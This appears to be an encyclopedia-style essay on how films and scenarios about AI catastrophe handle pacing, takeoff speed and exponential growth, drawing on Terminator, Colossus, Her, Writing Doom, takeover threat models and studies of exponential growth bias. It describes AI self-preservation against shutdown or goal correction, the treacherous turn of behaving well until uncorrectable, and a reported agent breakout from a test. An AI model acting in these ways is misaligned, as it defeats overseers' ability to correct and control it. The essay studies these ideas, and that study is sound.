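# Pacing, exponential growth and near-future realism in fiction about AI catastrophe

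## What this fiction is and why its realism is disputed

Fiction about AI catastrophe covers films, novels and written scenarios in which advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control and kills people or seizes power on a vast scale. The best-known example is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network named Skynet becomes intelligent, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with humanoid robots. One of the robots travels back in time to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. People who work on the real risk have complained for years that the film made the danger look silly.

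Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. She recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first spoke up about the dangers of AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The image leads readers to expect a scheming, hostile machine, but Javorsky says actual AI systems have no malevolence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank, argues that the serious literature is concerned with AI that is indifferent to people. Eden says critics nevertheless kept attacking the plots of films, and some even attributed those plots to researchers who had taken pains to disown them.

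It is hard to say how much harm the picture did. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation on the grounds that AI's possible harms "do not include an army of evil robots". But he is only one politician, and he might have favored light regulation anyway. A review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, complains instead that the films' picture of AI is at odds with reality and may hurt the technology's reputation. So critics accuse the same film of making people too relaxed about AI and too afraid of it, and both could be true of different viewers.

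### Four terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems designing better successors. Each successor is also better at design, so the cycle repeats. Eden traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which predates *The Terminator*.

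A quantity shows *exponential growth* when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Something that doubles each month is 2ⁿ times its starting size after n months, or about a thousand times after ten. Nearly all of that increase comes late, with about half in the final month.

### Films, warnings and scenarios

Three kinds of work deal with this subject, and each has to satisfy different people. Commercial films and novels may warn, but they have to entertain a paying audience. WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to films about AI, includes *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *WarGames* (1983) and the children's film *WALL-E* (2008). Nobody made any of these chiefly to get a law passed.

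Short warning films are made to promote a cause. The usual example is *Slaughterbots*, which is about swarms of small AI-driven drones. Campaigners showed it at the United Nations. Such a film can state its message bluntly in a few minutes, but it has little time to make viewers care about a character.

Some researchers write scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of a possible future meant to inform forecasts or planning. Other researchers read them and will object if a step does not follow from the one before. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025. In practice, scenarios are not always kept separate from other fiction. The *Existential risk fiction* page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, gives *The Terminator* as an example of the genre and also links to *AI 2027*.

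### The proposal for a realistic blockbuster

The clearest call for realism is *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) The post proposes a commercial film that would campaign about the danger of AI and be as careful about detail as a forecast. According to the post, experts called for a slowdown and none came. When the public hears that AI might kill everyone, they think of the Terminator and dismiss the idea, and hardly anyone outside a small circle will sit through the theory. A film might reach them, the post suggests, if it isn't a lecture.

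The writer wants the story to open in mid-2025 with "stupid agents" (programs that carry out tasks on their own, but badly), flawed chatbots, and characters who worry about them while everyone else follows wars, Trump and celebrity gossip. AI should then improve so slowly that the world ends only in the last few minutes. Companies and people should appear under thin disguises, such as "OpenBrain", "Nole Tusk" and "Samuel Allmen". The deaths should frighten viewers and require as few leaps beyond existing technology as possible, ideally involving machines that the public has by then grudgingly accepted for ordinary jobs. The writer rejects stock robot villains ("Forget Terminator or HAL entirely"); HAL is the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001*.

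The design reflects the writer's view of why people fail to worry. They struggle to picture exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias, and the writer's example is Covid. They also have a normalcy bias, the expectation that life will go on much as it has. Someone can read a headline promising a century of progress in ten years and shrug because they can't imagine living a life that changes so much so fast.

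This explains why the slow start and the late ending belong together. If a two-hour film covers ten doublings of AI ability and gives each twelve minutes, the AI has about 3% of its final ability after one hour and reaches half only twelve minutes before the end. Viewers who judged the danger by the first hour would make the same mistake as the characters. The idea is neat, but viewers might not sit through such a slow first hour.

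The writer hopes that such a film would be widely discussed on talk shows, encourage legislators to limit computing power and require tests before release, and make an agreement with China easier. The writer's main precedent is *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war. The writer claims no experience as a director or screenwriter and acknowledges more than once that the whole idea may be wrong.

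Some of the replies improve on it. One reader wanted the film to start in the present and move on to things that will probably happen soon, so that people remember the film when they happen. The same reader preferred an AI that only does what its makers told it to, since audiences have seen plenty of evil ones. Another found *That Alien Message*, a short film on the theme, brilliant but unlikely to persuade, because it isn't set in our reality, gives viewers nobody to identify with, and has a narrator who leaves them no room to form their own opinion.

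### Doubts about paying for realism

Someone who shares all of this film's aims could still think it a poor use of money. A screenwriter who must keep to plausible technology gives up most of the plots that sell. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) took roughly $520 million at the box office with a time-travelling robot in the lead, and a story about steadily improving chatbots has no such attraction. Famous disaster films are also a misleading sample, because for each one that people remember there are many that hardly anyone saw. Even if the film drew a large audience, viewers would have to come to believe in the danger, and their belief would then have to reduce it. The same money could go to technical research or policy work, which are also uncertain but do not depend on a hit. The best counterargument is that a small chance of a very large effect can be worth paying for, which is true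 but applies equally to any unmade film.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter, citing an acquaintance, put funding for the whole field of alignment (the work of preventing misalignment) at around $150 million and asked whether anyone in it could afford to make a blockbuster. Another answered that Hollywood is the obvious source of funds and that two films on the subject were already in production, including *Alignment*, a thriller with Joe Wright as director. On this view, people worried about AI should write treatments and pitch the idea to anyone they know in the film business. That would certainly cost them less than funding a film themselves, but a studio that pays for a film also decides how it ends, and may well want to put robots back in the story.

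Others doubt that extinction is the right subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, argues for organising people around everyday concerns, which can make AI a political issue and create demand for regulation. It would start from worries like deepfakes and lost jobs, which the LessWrong writer takes as a sign that people have missed the real danger. Javorsky's institute has instead sponsored hopeful fiction. It runs a competition for imagined futures with friendly AI and joined in a contest for television scripts in which AI serves people fairly. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Javorsky told Scientific American, and she thinks the same holds for futures worth wanting.

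Another objection is that realism may distort a viewer's judgement. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are plausible, we will overrate the futures that make good stories, which he called "good-story bias". In an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *seeking tangible examples of ai catastrophes*, a commenter quoted the passage and argued that most of the probability of existential catastrophe lies in outcomes that make no clear story. If so, accurate office furniture and familiar companies could make matters worse by making one invented sequence of events seem more credible than it is.

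Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 article, applies this suspicion to the researchers' own scenarios. Films often show a single moment that changes everything and a lone genius who brings it about. *The Imitation Game*, a film about the codebreaker Alan Turing, shows him with a team of about six, when thousands of people were involved. The article finds the same simplification in stories where one AI system crosses a threshold, improves itself within days and takes over the world, and it points out that the paper on Meta's Llama 3.1 model credits or thanks 736 people. Later events have weakened part of the argument. The article described a hypothetical science chatbot that suggests hacking into someone else's data centre, and argued that nobody would have a reason to let it act on the suggestion. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out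 of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, though nobody had told them to. The warning about storytelling still holds, because a scenario with one machine and one turning point is easier to follow than a likely future would be, which is a reason to trust it a little less.

### Is *The Terminator* so unrealistic?

A blogger who writes as skluug, and who disclaims any relevant expertise, answered the original complaint in *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* (2022) by arguing that the critics have misremembered the film. The argument for worrying about AI is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* contains both ideas. Journalists and researchers who reject the comparison usually say that real AI would not spontaneously come to hate humanity. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk,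 said on a podcast in 2021 that films about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had done the cause some damage.

Skynet acts to protect itself, not out of hatred. In the first *Terminator* film, a character says it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. Researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. Systems with very different goals will tend to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because these make almost any goal easier to reach. HAL kills for much the same reason, after learning that the crew are discussing whether to shut it down. In *The Matrix* (1999), by contrast, a program does express hatred, telling a captive that humanity is a disease.

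skluug is right about the machine's motive, and Eden, who calls Skynet malevolent, is wrong, or at least contradicted by the script. But the film explains that motive in a few lines and spends the rest of its running time on chases and gunfights that people can win. Butterick calls the robot army economically irrational, since a machine that wanted people dead would have simpler and cheaper methods. skluug concedes that the time travel is unrealistic and that the film hardly shows superintelligence, because humans who faced it would have no chance and there would be no film. skluug concludes that the real thing would be "worse than Terminator", which is fair but only partly answers the complaint, because a viewer can still come away from an accurate premise with the wrong picture of how the danger would look.

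skluug's other argument is about candour. Someone who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines that wipe out humanity, will leave listeners wondering whether they misheard or whether the speaker is hiding something. Better to admit that it sounds crazy and carry on.

Events have since made such plots seem less far-fetched to some journalists. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Associated Press ran a story by Kellman and Bahr (2026), *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. In September, Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow (2026) laughed a good deal but were also uneasy in *Cineplexity*, an NPR conversation about films with killer AI. Detrow could not believe that Cameron's old films now "feel like really important real-life warnings". Brumfiel doubted that the world was heading for the Terminator scenario "just yet", and found *Ex Machina*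 (2014) more frightening because the audience realises at the end that it never knew what the robot was thinking. The journalists' unease is weak evidence of how the public feels, but it does suggest that how silly a plot seems depends partly on the year in which one watches it.

Any writer who wants to do better than *The Terminator* therefore has some practical problems to solve. One is how long a story can delay its catastrophe before the audience loses interest, and whether a late ending teaches anything that an early one would not. Another is how to make viewers feel exponential growth, which *Terminator 2* mentions in a line about Skynet learning "at a geometric rate" that lasts only seconds. A story set in the present may persuade viewers that it could happen to them, or it may look out of date by the time it is released. A thinly disguised billionaire may add to the realism or merely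 get a laugh, and may provoke legal threats. All of this effort assumes that stories change what people believe and what governments do, which is an empirical claim.

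## How stories pace the arrival of danger

In a film, story time is how long the events take for the characters, and screen time is how long the audience spends watching them. The two rarely match. A ten-year war can take up a whole film or a single line of dialogue, and viewers tend to judge how important an event is by how much screen time it gets.

In a November 2024 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*, the British filmmaker said that people get into a big story more easily through a very small piece of it. Her example was the *Iliad*, which covers about two weeks of a ten-year war and leaves listeners to imagine the rest.

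For most subjects, how quickly the danger arrives is a matter of craft, but in fiction about AI catastrophe, researchers disagree about how long the central event would take. They call that event *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years. A screenwriter whose computer becomes superintelligent overnight is depicting a fast takeoff, probably without knowing about the dispute.

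### Three films, three speeds

*Terminator 2* tells the audience the outcome and the date before the plot starts. Over a shot of a burnt playground, Sarah Connor says in voiceover that three billion people died on August 29, 1997. Nearly everything else takes place over a few days in 1995, and partway through, a reprogrammed Terminator explains how the war will come about.

In *Terminator 2*, which is set in 1995, the computer company Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computer systems in three years. Stealth bombers fitted with its computers fly without crews and have a perfect record. Congress then passes a bill to fund Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997 (the dates don't quite fit, since three years after 1995 is 1998), and people no longer make the decisions in strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 a.m. on August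 29. When its operators try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back.

All this takes roughly a minute of screen time, and the audience never watches Skynet grow. They see a broken chip and a metal arm in a company vault, and an engineer, Miles Dyson, who is delighted by what he is learning from them. Dyson once asked his employers where the chip came from, but he let it go when they told him not to ask. Sarah has been warning everyone, but her doctors regard the warning as a symptom and have locked her in a psychiatric hospital.

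The most convincing step in the Terminator's account is the one about the bombers. A perfect record is a good reason to trust a machine with more, and it is easy to imagine a real government reasoning that way. But the bombers get only a sentence, and the story depends on the moment Skynet becomes self-aware. Everything works until then, and nuclear war follows. This suits an action film well. If a single chip leads to a single machine that becomes self-aware on a particular night, a handful of people with explosives can prevent the war, and they do. The sequels had to undo this. In the third film the heroes have only delayed the war, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) Skynet is gone but a different military AI, Legion, has taken its place. This is fairly realistic, since destroying one supplier does not end the demand for military AI.

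In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the danger grows in steps that take hours or days. The United States gives a computer called Colossus sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain where nobody can tamper with it. Almost at once, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, is curious, and the politicians agree. The two machines begin with simple arithmetic and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody in the room can follow. Both governments become alarmed and cut the line. The machines demand it back, and when they don't get it they fire missiles. The governments reconnect them, but too late to stop one of the missiles. People spend the rest of the film trying in secret to regain control, and Colossus catches them. At the end it offers humanity a choice between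 peace under its rule and death.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the audience can see the danger from the first scenes, in which heavy doors close on a machine with no off switch. The president presents this as the system's great merit. When Colossus works better than its builders had thought possible, Forbin is proud, and the characters ignore the warning. After that, each concession is reasonable given the previous one, and viewers can point to the scene where they would have stopped. Viewers of *Terminator 2* can't do that with Skynet, because they never see anybody make the decisions.

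Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is relevant here only for its pacing, since it is a love story in which nobody dies. A lonely man named Theodore buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha. It sorts his email, makes him laugh and becomes his girlfriend. Most of the two-hour film shows their dates, jokes, jealousy and a quarrel. Over the same months, the operating systems become far more intelligent than people, almost entirely off screen.

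In *Her*, Theodore learns of Samantha's growing abilities through a series of remarks. She tells him she chose her name by reading a whole book of baby names in a fraction of a second. On a picnic she says she is glad not to be stuck in a body that will die. Later she introduces him to an artificial version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts, which she and other systems have made, and asks to go on talking to it without words. Then, for a few frightening minutes, she does not answer him. When she returns, she explains that she and the others have rewritten themselves so that they no longer need matter to run on. This is the biggest technical event in the film, and it happens while the camera is on Theodore worrying about his phone. He then asks for the first time how many others she is talking to, and she tells him there are 8,316 and that she is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards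 all the systems leave.

Theodore ignores the warnings because he hears them as a girlfriend's confidences. If the systems intended to kill everyone, *Her* could keep nearly every scene and change only the last few minutes. Until then, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would look just as charming. This makes the film a better model of hidden danger than either of the other two. The method's drawback is that the audience sees too little of the change to judge whether it was plausible.

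### What researchers think the story time is

The *Terminator 2* pattern also appears in serious theory about AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described an intelligence explosion that starts from a "seed AI". In the passage that Understanding AI quotes, the seed may begin below human level in most respects, as long as it is good at coding and AI research. Under some conditions, its self-improvement leads to radical superintelligence, in the fastest case within "minutes, hours, or days". Bostrom thought that the first system to get there might become a *singleton*, a single entity in control of the whole world. Unlike Skynet's story, the theory doesn't require the machine to become self-aware. Otherwise, both involve one system and a short period in which everything is decided, and most people learn of it afterwards.

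Other researchers who expect AI to go badly expect a slower decline. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described one in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first of its two halves, machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure and much worse at pursuing what they want. For instance, AI reduces reported crimes by more than it reduces actual crimes, and raises people's wealth on paper while they lose effective control over resources. As each institution improves its figures, people gradually lose the ability to notice that the figures no longer reflect their lives, or to do anything about it.

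The second half of Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" describes training that produces some influence-seeking systems, because such systems often score well. They behave well as long as doing so serves their ends. Then a shock arrives, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, and so many automated systems fail or turn against people at once that people cannot recover. This version ends violently, so it is a little unfair to call it undramatic, but people have lost long before the shock, and a different one would have had the same effect.

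*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and describes a catastrophe without any grab for power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a ruler who neglects them suffers for it. That dependence weakens as AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human labour and judgement. A state that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to respond to its citizens, and can then write rules that favour automated industry even more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, without any AI system plotting against anyone.

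Such accounts are very hard to film because they have no single villain to confront, only many systems that each do more or less what their owners asked. The hero has no place to attack and no deadline to meet. Worse, many of the steps look like improvements. A film can show a man losing his job, but it has trouble showing that his vote counts for less than it did ten years ago, since he still votes in the same place and in the same way.

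A story can find a decisive moment in a diffuse catastrophe by showing only a small part of it, as the *Iliad* does with the Trojan War. Gus Docker, who interviewed Shepherd for the Future of Life Institute, mentioned *Margin Call* (2011), a film about the financial crisis in which people mostly sit in offices and talk about events elsewhere. The crisis had thousands of participants and no mastermind, much like the catastrophe in Christiano's account. *Margin Call* makes the crisis watchable by staying inside one bank for about a day, as its executives decide whether to sell assets they know are worthless. This works well, but a viewer could leave thinking that better people in that room would have prevented the crisis.

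### Lee's complaint about Hollywood plots

Timothy B. Lee argues in an Understanding AI article that AI doom scenarios have the simplicity of a film. He criticises *The Imitation Game* for the speed of its breakthrough as well as the size of its codebreaking team. In the film's climax, Turing is in a bar when he realises that German messages often contain the same phrases. He runs back to his machine and breaks the code in under three minutes. Lee says cryptographers of the time already knew the technique, and the real team spent months reducing the time it took to read messages. He groups AI takeoff with this scene and with Neo swallowing the red pill in *The Matrix*.

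Lee accepted that AI can help to improve AI, and thought it had already begun to do so by 2024. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 model he counted more than 30 places where the company had used earlier or unfinished Llama models to filter out poor training data or produce good data. Meta's human team also grew over the same period, from about 170 people credited in the Llama 2 paper to 736 in its successor. According to Lee, Bostrom could picture an AI designing a better version of itself because in 2014 it still made sense to think of one designer and one design. A modern model comes out of a long process of gathering data, building data centres and testing that takes a large staff months. Lee expected that coding agents might write 80, 90 or 95% of the code for new models within a few years, but he did not expect anyone to be able to identify the moment when they took over from human programmers.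 Even if there were such a moment, he thought, productivity need not jump, because AI would already have been doing most of the work.

Lee argues that a singleton is unlikely because AI companies sell copies of their models. The world has far more computing power than one copy can use well, so a company that wants to recover its investment will run many copies for many customers. If one copy tries to take over the world, everyone else can ask theirs for advice. Lee compares this to chess, where a person with a strong chess program has a fair chance against another strong program. This works only if the program is on that person's side. The governments in *Colossus* each have a machine built to guard against the other's, which is a strong version of Lee's safeguard, but the machines join forces as soon as they can communicate. A film proves nothing about real systems, but Lee still needs some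 reason to think that copies of the same model, with the same training and the same faults, would oppose each other if one of them tried to take over.

Lee also doubts the gradual accounts, such as those of Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, in which people create billions of AI systems that slowly become richer and more powerful than their makers. He suspects that these accounts come from picturing AI systems as people with ambitions. The software that drives Waymo's cars keeps no memory of a ride after it ends, and nobody expects AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to want anything. He would let AI make tactical choices, such as when to overtake a parked car, and leave the destination to the passenger.

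Lee uses Turing again to answer the objection that a superintelligence's advice might be too deep for people to judge. Lee argues that the misunderstood genius is another film cliché, and that the real Turing could explain his machines to his superiors and make them simple enough for hundreds of women to operate. This is the weakest part of the article, because a clear explanation can still be dishonest. Turing's superiors could also check that the decoded messages were in German, while people might have no similar way to check a superintelligence's advice.

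Lee's claim about pace matters most for a screenwriter, and the best reply to it is a short comment underneath by an unnamed reader, who says that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only "once the last few human bottlenecks are automated". Simple arithmetic shows why this objection is serious. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction p of the working time on a project and does its part instantly. The project then goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work, five times at 80%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. On these assumptions, nearly all of the acceleration comes from handing over the last part of the work, which Lee supposed would change little because AI already did most of it.

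Another reader sided with Lee, citing self-driving cars. Engineers quickly solved the first and easiest 80% of the problem, and people assumed the rest would follow at the same rate. But the remaining 20% contained all the strange cases, any one of which could make the system unusable. If AI research is like that, the last bottlenecks could remain for a long time.

### The figures from 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has since reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its own software, in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share had been in the low single digits. Lee's guess about the share was therefore good, and "a few years" turned out to be less than two. He also seems to have been right that the change would not happen on a single night. Still, a rise from almost nothing to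 four-fifths in about fifteen months is much more abrupt than his article would lead readers to expect.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. It deserves some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has a commercial interest in a rising figure. Despite the increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

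If a machine writes four-fifths of a team's code and the team does not even double its speed, then writing code was never four-fifths of the job. By the arithmetic above, the remaining human work and the wait for experiments must still take more than half the time the whole project used to take. Lee predicted this, and his critic would too, since the critic thinks little happens until the bottlenecks are nearly gone. So the figures support Lee's description of the recent past but do little to settle the disagreement about the future. They do count against the plainest version of Bostrom's fast case, in which a machine with a talent for coding and AI research needs little else, though Anthropic's systems may not have enough of that talent yet.

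The critic's view is awkward for fiction because most of the story it implies looks uneventful. A faithful film would show an office where a machine does more of the work every month, the staff spend more time in meetings, and new models come out at about the usual rate. This routine would change only if the critic is right, and then only shortly before the end.

### An opponent nobody can beat

A filmmaker who has shown takeoff, at whatever speed, still has to work out what to do with the superintelligence on screen. Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about this problem. In it, the writers of a British political drama learn that their executives want artificial superintelligence as the villain of the sixth season. The film won the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for creative work explaining the risks of superintelligence, which drew more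 than 180 entries. The organisers had planned five prizes of $10,000 and added a grand prize of $20,000 because they liked Shepherd's film so much.

The room contains a sceptical head writer and a newcomer, Max, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning and writes fan fiction. Early on, one of them objects that a superintelligence would make a poor villain because it would be too easy to defeat, and the other says it would be impossible to defeat. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that most viewers probably start with the first view, thinking someone would just turn the machine off, and that the exchange shows them how far away the other view is.

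To find a plot, the writers split into Team Human and Team ASI and propose moves. Team Human asks the machine to let them correct its goals. It refuses, because a system that wants something has no reason to give up wanting it, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Team Human tries to change its code by force, but the machine has already copied itself to a million hard drives. They then decide to cut the electricity everywhere, but they would have to persuade the whole world to live without power to fight an enemy nobody can see. A careful machine would also have stayed hidden until it could keep the power on.

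Someone then asks how the machine would do all these things, and Max doesn't know. He compares it to playing Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. He can't say which moves it will make, only that he will lose. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help a screenwriter. Max would have to be as good as Stockfish to describe the winning moves, and a writer has the same difficulty inventing plans for a character far cleverer than any writer. One of the team complains that the other side keeps playing the "smartass" card, which is a fair complaint about drama. When one side can answer every move with something nobody has thought of, the audience stops trying to guess what will happen.

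Stories usually give the machine a weakness so that the heroes can defeat it. One of the writers suggests an off switch, and heroes who climb a tower and throw a MacGuffin (an object that matters only because the characters are after it) into a volcano. The writers know they could write that episode but don't want to. Many films have used a similar solution. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut gets inside HAL and disconnects it. In *Transcendence* (2014), a computer virus stops the machine, and in *Terminator 2* the heroes try to prevent Skynet's creation by dropping a chip and a mechanical arm into molten steel. *Terminator 3* (2003) leads viewers to expect the same kind of ending. John Connor hurries to destroy Skynet's central core, but discovers that there isn't one because the system is spread over thousands of ordinary computers, and he can't stop the missiles from launching.

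The weakness damages realism more than the robots do, because it restores the comforting idea that people can always switch the AI off. A viewer who has watched clever people do so in film after film has some reason to think it will always be possible. A character in *Writing Doom* complains that "Western story arcs train you to believe" that every fight can be won, whereas real people sometimes just lose. Shepherd said in the interview that she thinks people want the world to work in stories with heroes. She is wary of films with a message, including her own, because she knows she could have made one arguing that the risk doesn't matter.

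*Colossus* suggests that an unbeatable machine is less of a dramatic problem than the writers in *Writing Doom* fear. Its machine has no weakness and people lose, yet the contest lasts the whole second half because each plan seems plausible until it fails. The liveliest part of *Writing Doom* holds attention in the same way, through a game that the writers keep losing. An unbeatable opponent rules out an uncertain ending, but an audience can do without one for a while if it hasn't yet seen why the next idea won't work. It might not do so for ten episodes. The film proposed on LessWrong avoids the fight by leaving the end of the world until the last few minutes, so nobody has to write the superintelligence's moves.

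Shepherd's script originally left out the *treacherous turn*, the idea that bears most directly on pacing. An AI that wants something its makers would not allow has good reason to behave well while they can still switch it off, and to stop pretending only when they no longer can. A friend who works on AI safety had approved her first draft without this idea. About a week before filming, a second reader told her that the script was interesting but missed the main point, and that without it nothing in the story was very worrying. In the film, Max explains the idea through a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and must hire an adult to run it. Every candidate knows that the child is watching, so a dishonest one will be charming and may seem nicer than an honest one who forbids ice cream for dinner.

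Shepherd admits that the speech feels a little shoehorned in, but it was worth including because it undermines the assumption behind most slow build-ups that alert characters would see the danger growing. With a treacherous turn, the signs get better as the danger increases, like the perfect record of the stealth bombers. A screenwriter can still let the audience know more than the characters do. *Terminator 2* gives a date and a death toll in its first minute, which makes every later cheerful scene with Dyson uncomfortable to watch.

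The writers in *Writing Doom* call their producers, who tell them to drop the "super" and write about an ordinary AI. Max proposes moving the season from the future to the present, when there is still some time, and making it about preventing the machine from being built. The heroes could try to halt an arms race, gain time for research, or get governments to cooperate. This gives the story a contest again without giving the machine a magic weakness, because the opponents are now people, who have rivals and budgets and can change their minds.

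Shepherd's work has moved in a similar direction. Her next short film, *Seat at the Table*, is about a girl named Eva who visits her father's AI company and meets its main AI system, Liam, whom she imagines as a polite and precocious boy. The company's co-founder says that the newest version is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control what he has made. Early drafts focused more on the risks, and Shepherd writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that she struggled with them. She then remembered that she had chosen the subject because it was interesting as well as important, and gave the film "a sense of wonder", which she thinks made it much better.

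Shepherd has gone further in planning the project after that. AI stories, including hers, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating", she writes. The usual remedy is a hopeful picture of the future, like those Javorsky's institute has sponsored, but she says such pictures do almost nothing for her. She wants to try "making prevention sexy" instead. This is a sensible answer to the trouble in the writers' room, because the story can end before anyone has to fight a superintelligence. But it creates another pacing problem, because if the characters succeed, the audience has to feel the scale of a catastrophe that never arrives.

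## How stories show exponential growth

If an AI's abilities double at regular intervals, a writer can calculate how much they would grow, even if the catastrophe never arrives in the story. The formula is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d), where N₀ is the starting quantity, N(t) is the quantity after time t, and d is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. If d is four months, the quantity doubles three times a year, so it is eight times its starting value after one year and 32,768 times after five.

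Exponential growth is easy to calculate but hard to grasp intuitively. In an old riddle, a water lily doubles in size every day and covers a whole pond on the thirtieth day. It covers half the pond on the twenty-ninth day, but less than 1% a week before the end, when anyone walking past would think the pond was fine.

### How badly people guess

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Nine in ten people gave less than half of that.

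Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar modelled the error in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were αe^(βb). Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would get it right. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, that means continuing the series from 148 to about 400 with numbers and about 180 with a graph. A filmmaker who shows the audience a graph may therefore convey exponential growth less well than one who shows the numbers.

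Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and warns against citing canonical work without checking it. But later experiments with other designs have repeatedly found the same bias. Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond, which is easier to picture, and people still underestimated the growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that showing people more of the series didn't help either. People seem to pick a growth factor that is too small and then apply it consistently. If the same is true of film audiences, a longer montage of improving machines will not stop them from underestimating the growth.

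The pandemic let psychologists study how people perceive exponential growth in something they cared about. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if growth had been nearly linear. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. An audience that made the same mistake with a film about AI would expect too much of the machine in the early scenes and too little in the late ones.

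In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences warning them that many people make this mistake and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they were more supportive of social distancing. The third study gave everyone the same facts, the current number of cases and the doubling time, and asked for the number in 15 days. One group also had to guess the number at three-day steps along the way. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the people who guessed only the final number, and they too were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

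Wording also matters. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss university students about a made-up epidemic that would grow from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others read, equivalently, that cases doubled every three days. Some had to say how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

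Among students who were given the growth rate and guessed a number of cases, 90% underestimated the growth, and the median answer was 15,000. Among those given the doubling time, 67% underestimated it, and the median was 256,000, still only a quarter of the correct number. Students who guessed a length of time did much better. Their median answer was exactly right, and the share who expected the millionth case too late was 42% with the growth rate and 21% with the doubling time. Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. In the second study by Lammers and colleagues, a warning did help, but it included a doubling time that the control group never saw, and that number may explain most of the improvement.

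Timmers and Wagenaar had already tried the cleverer method of presenting growth as decline. Population growth, for example, can be described as a fall in the land available per person, and inflation as a fall in what a dollar buys. When 35 students in Utrecht continued series that shrank exponentially, about a quarter of them got the predictions right, and the typical β rose from about 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.65. The gain was smaller with graphs. Shrinking series are probably easier to predict because they change most at the beginning, where people can see it, and cannot fall below zero.

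Based on these experiments, a screenwriter should have a character say that the system doubles every four months rather than that it improves by 19% a month. Better still, the character could say when the system will be able to do a particular thing, or the film could show something running out. However, the participants weren't watching a film, and viewers who can estimate a number correctly won't necessarily be frightened by it.

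### Fifteen doublings in two hours

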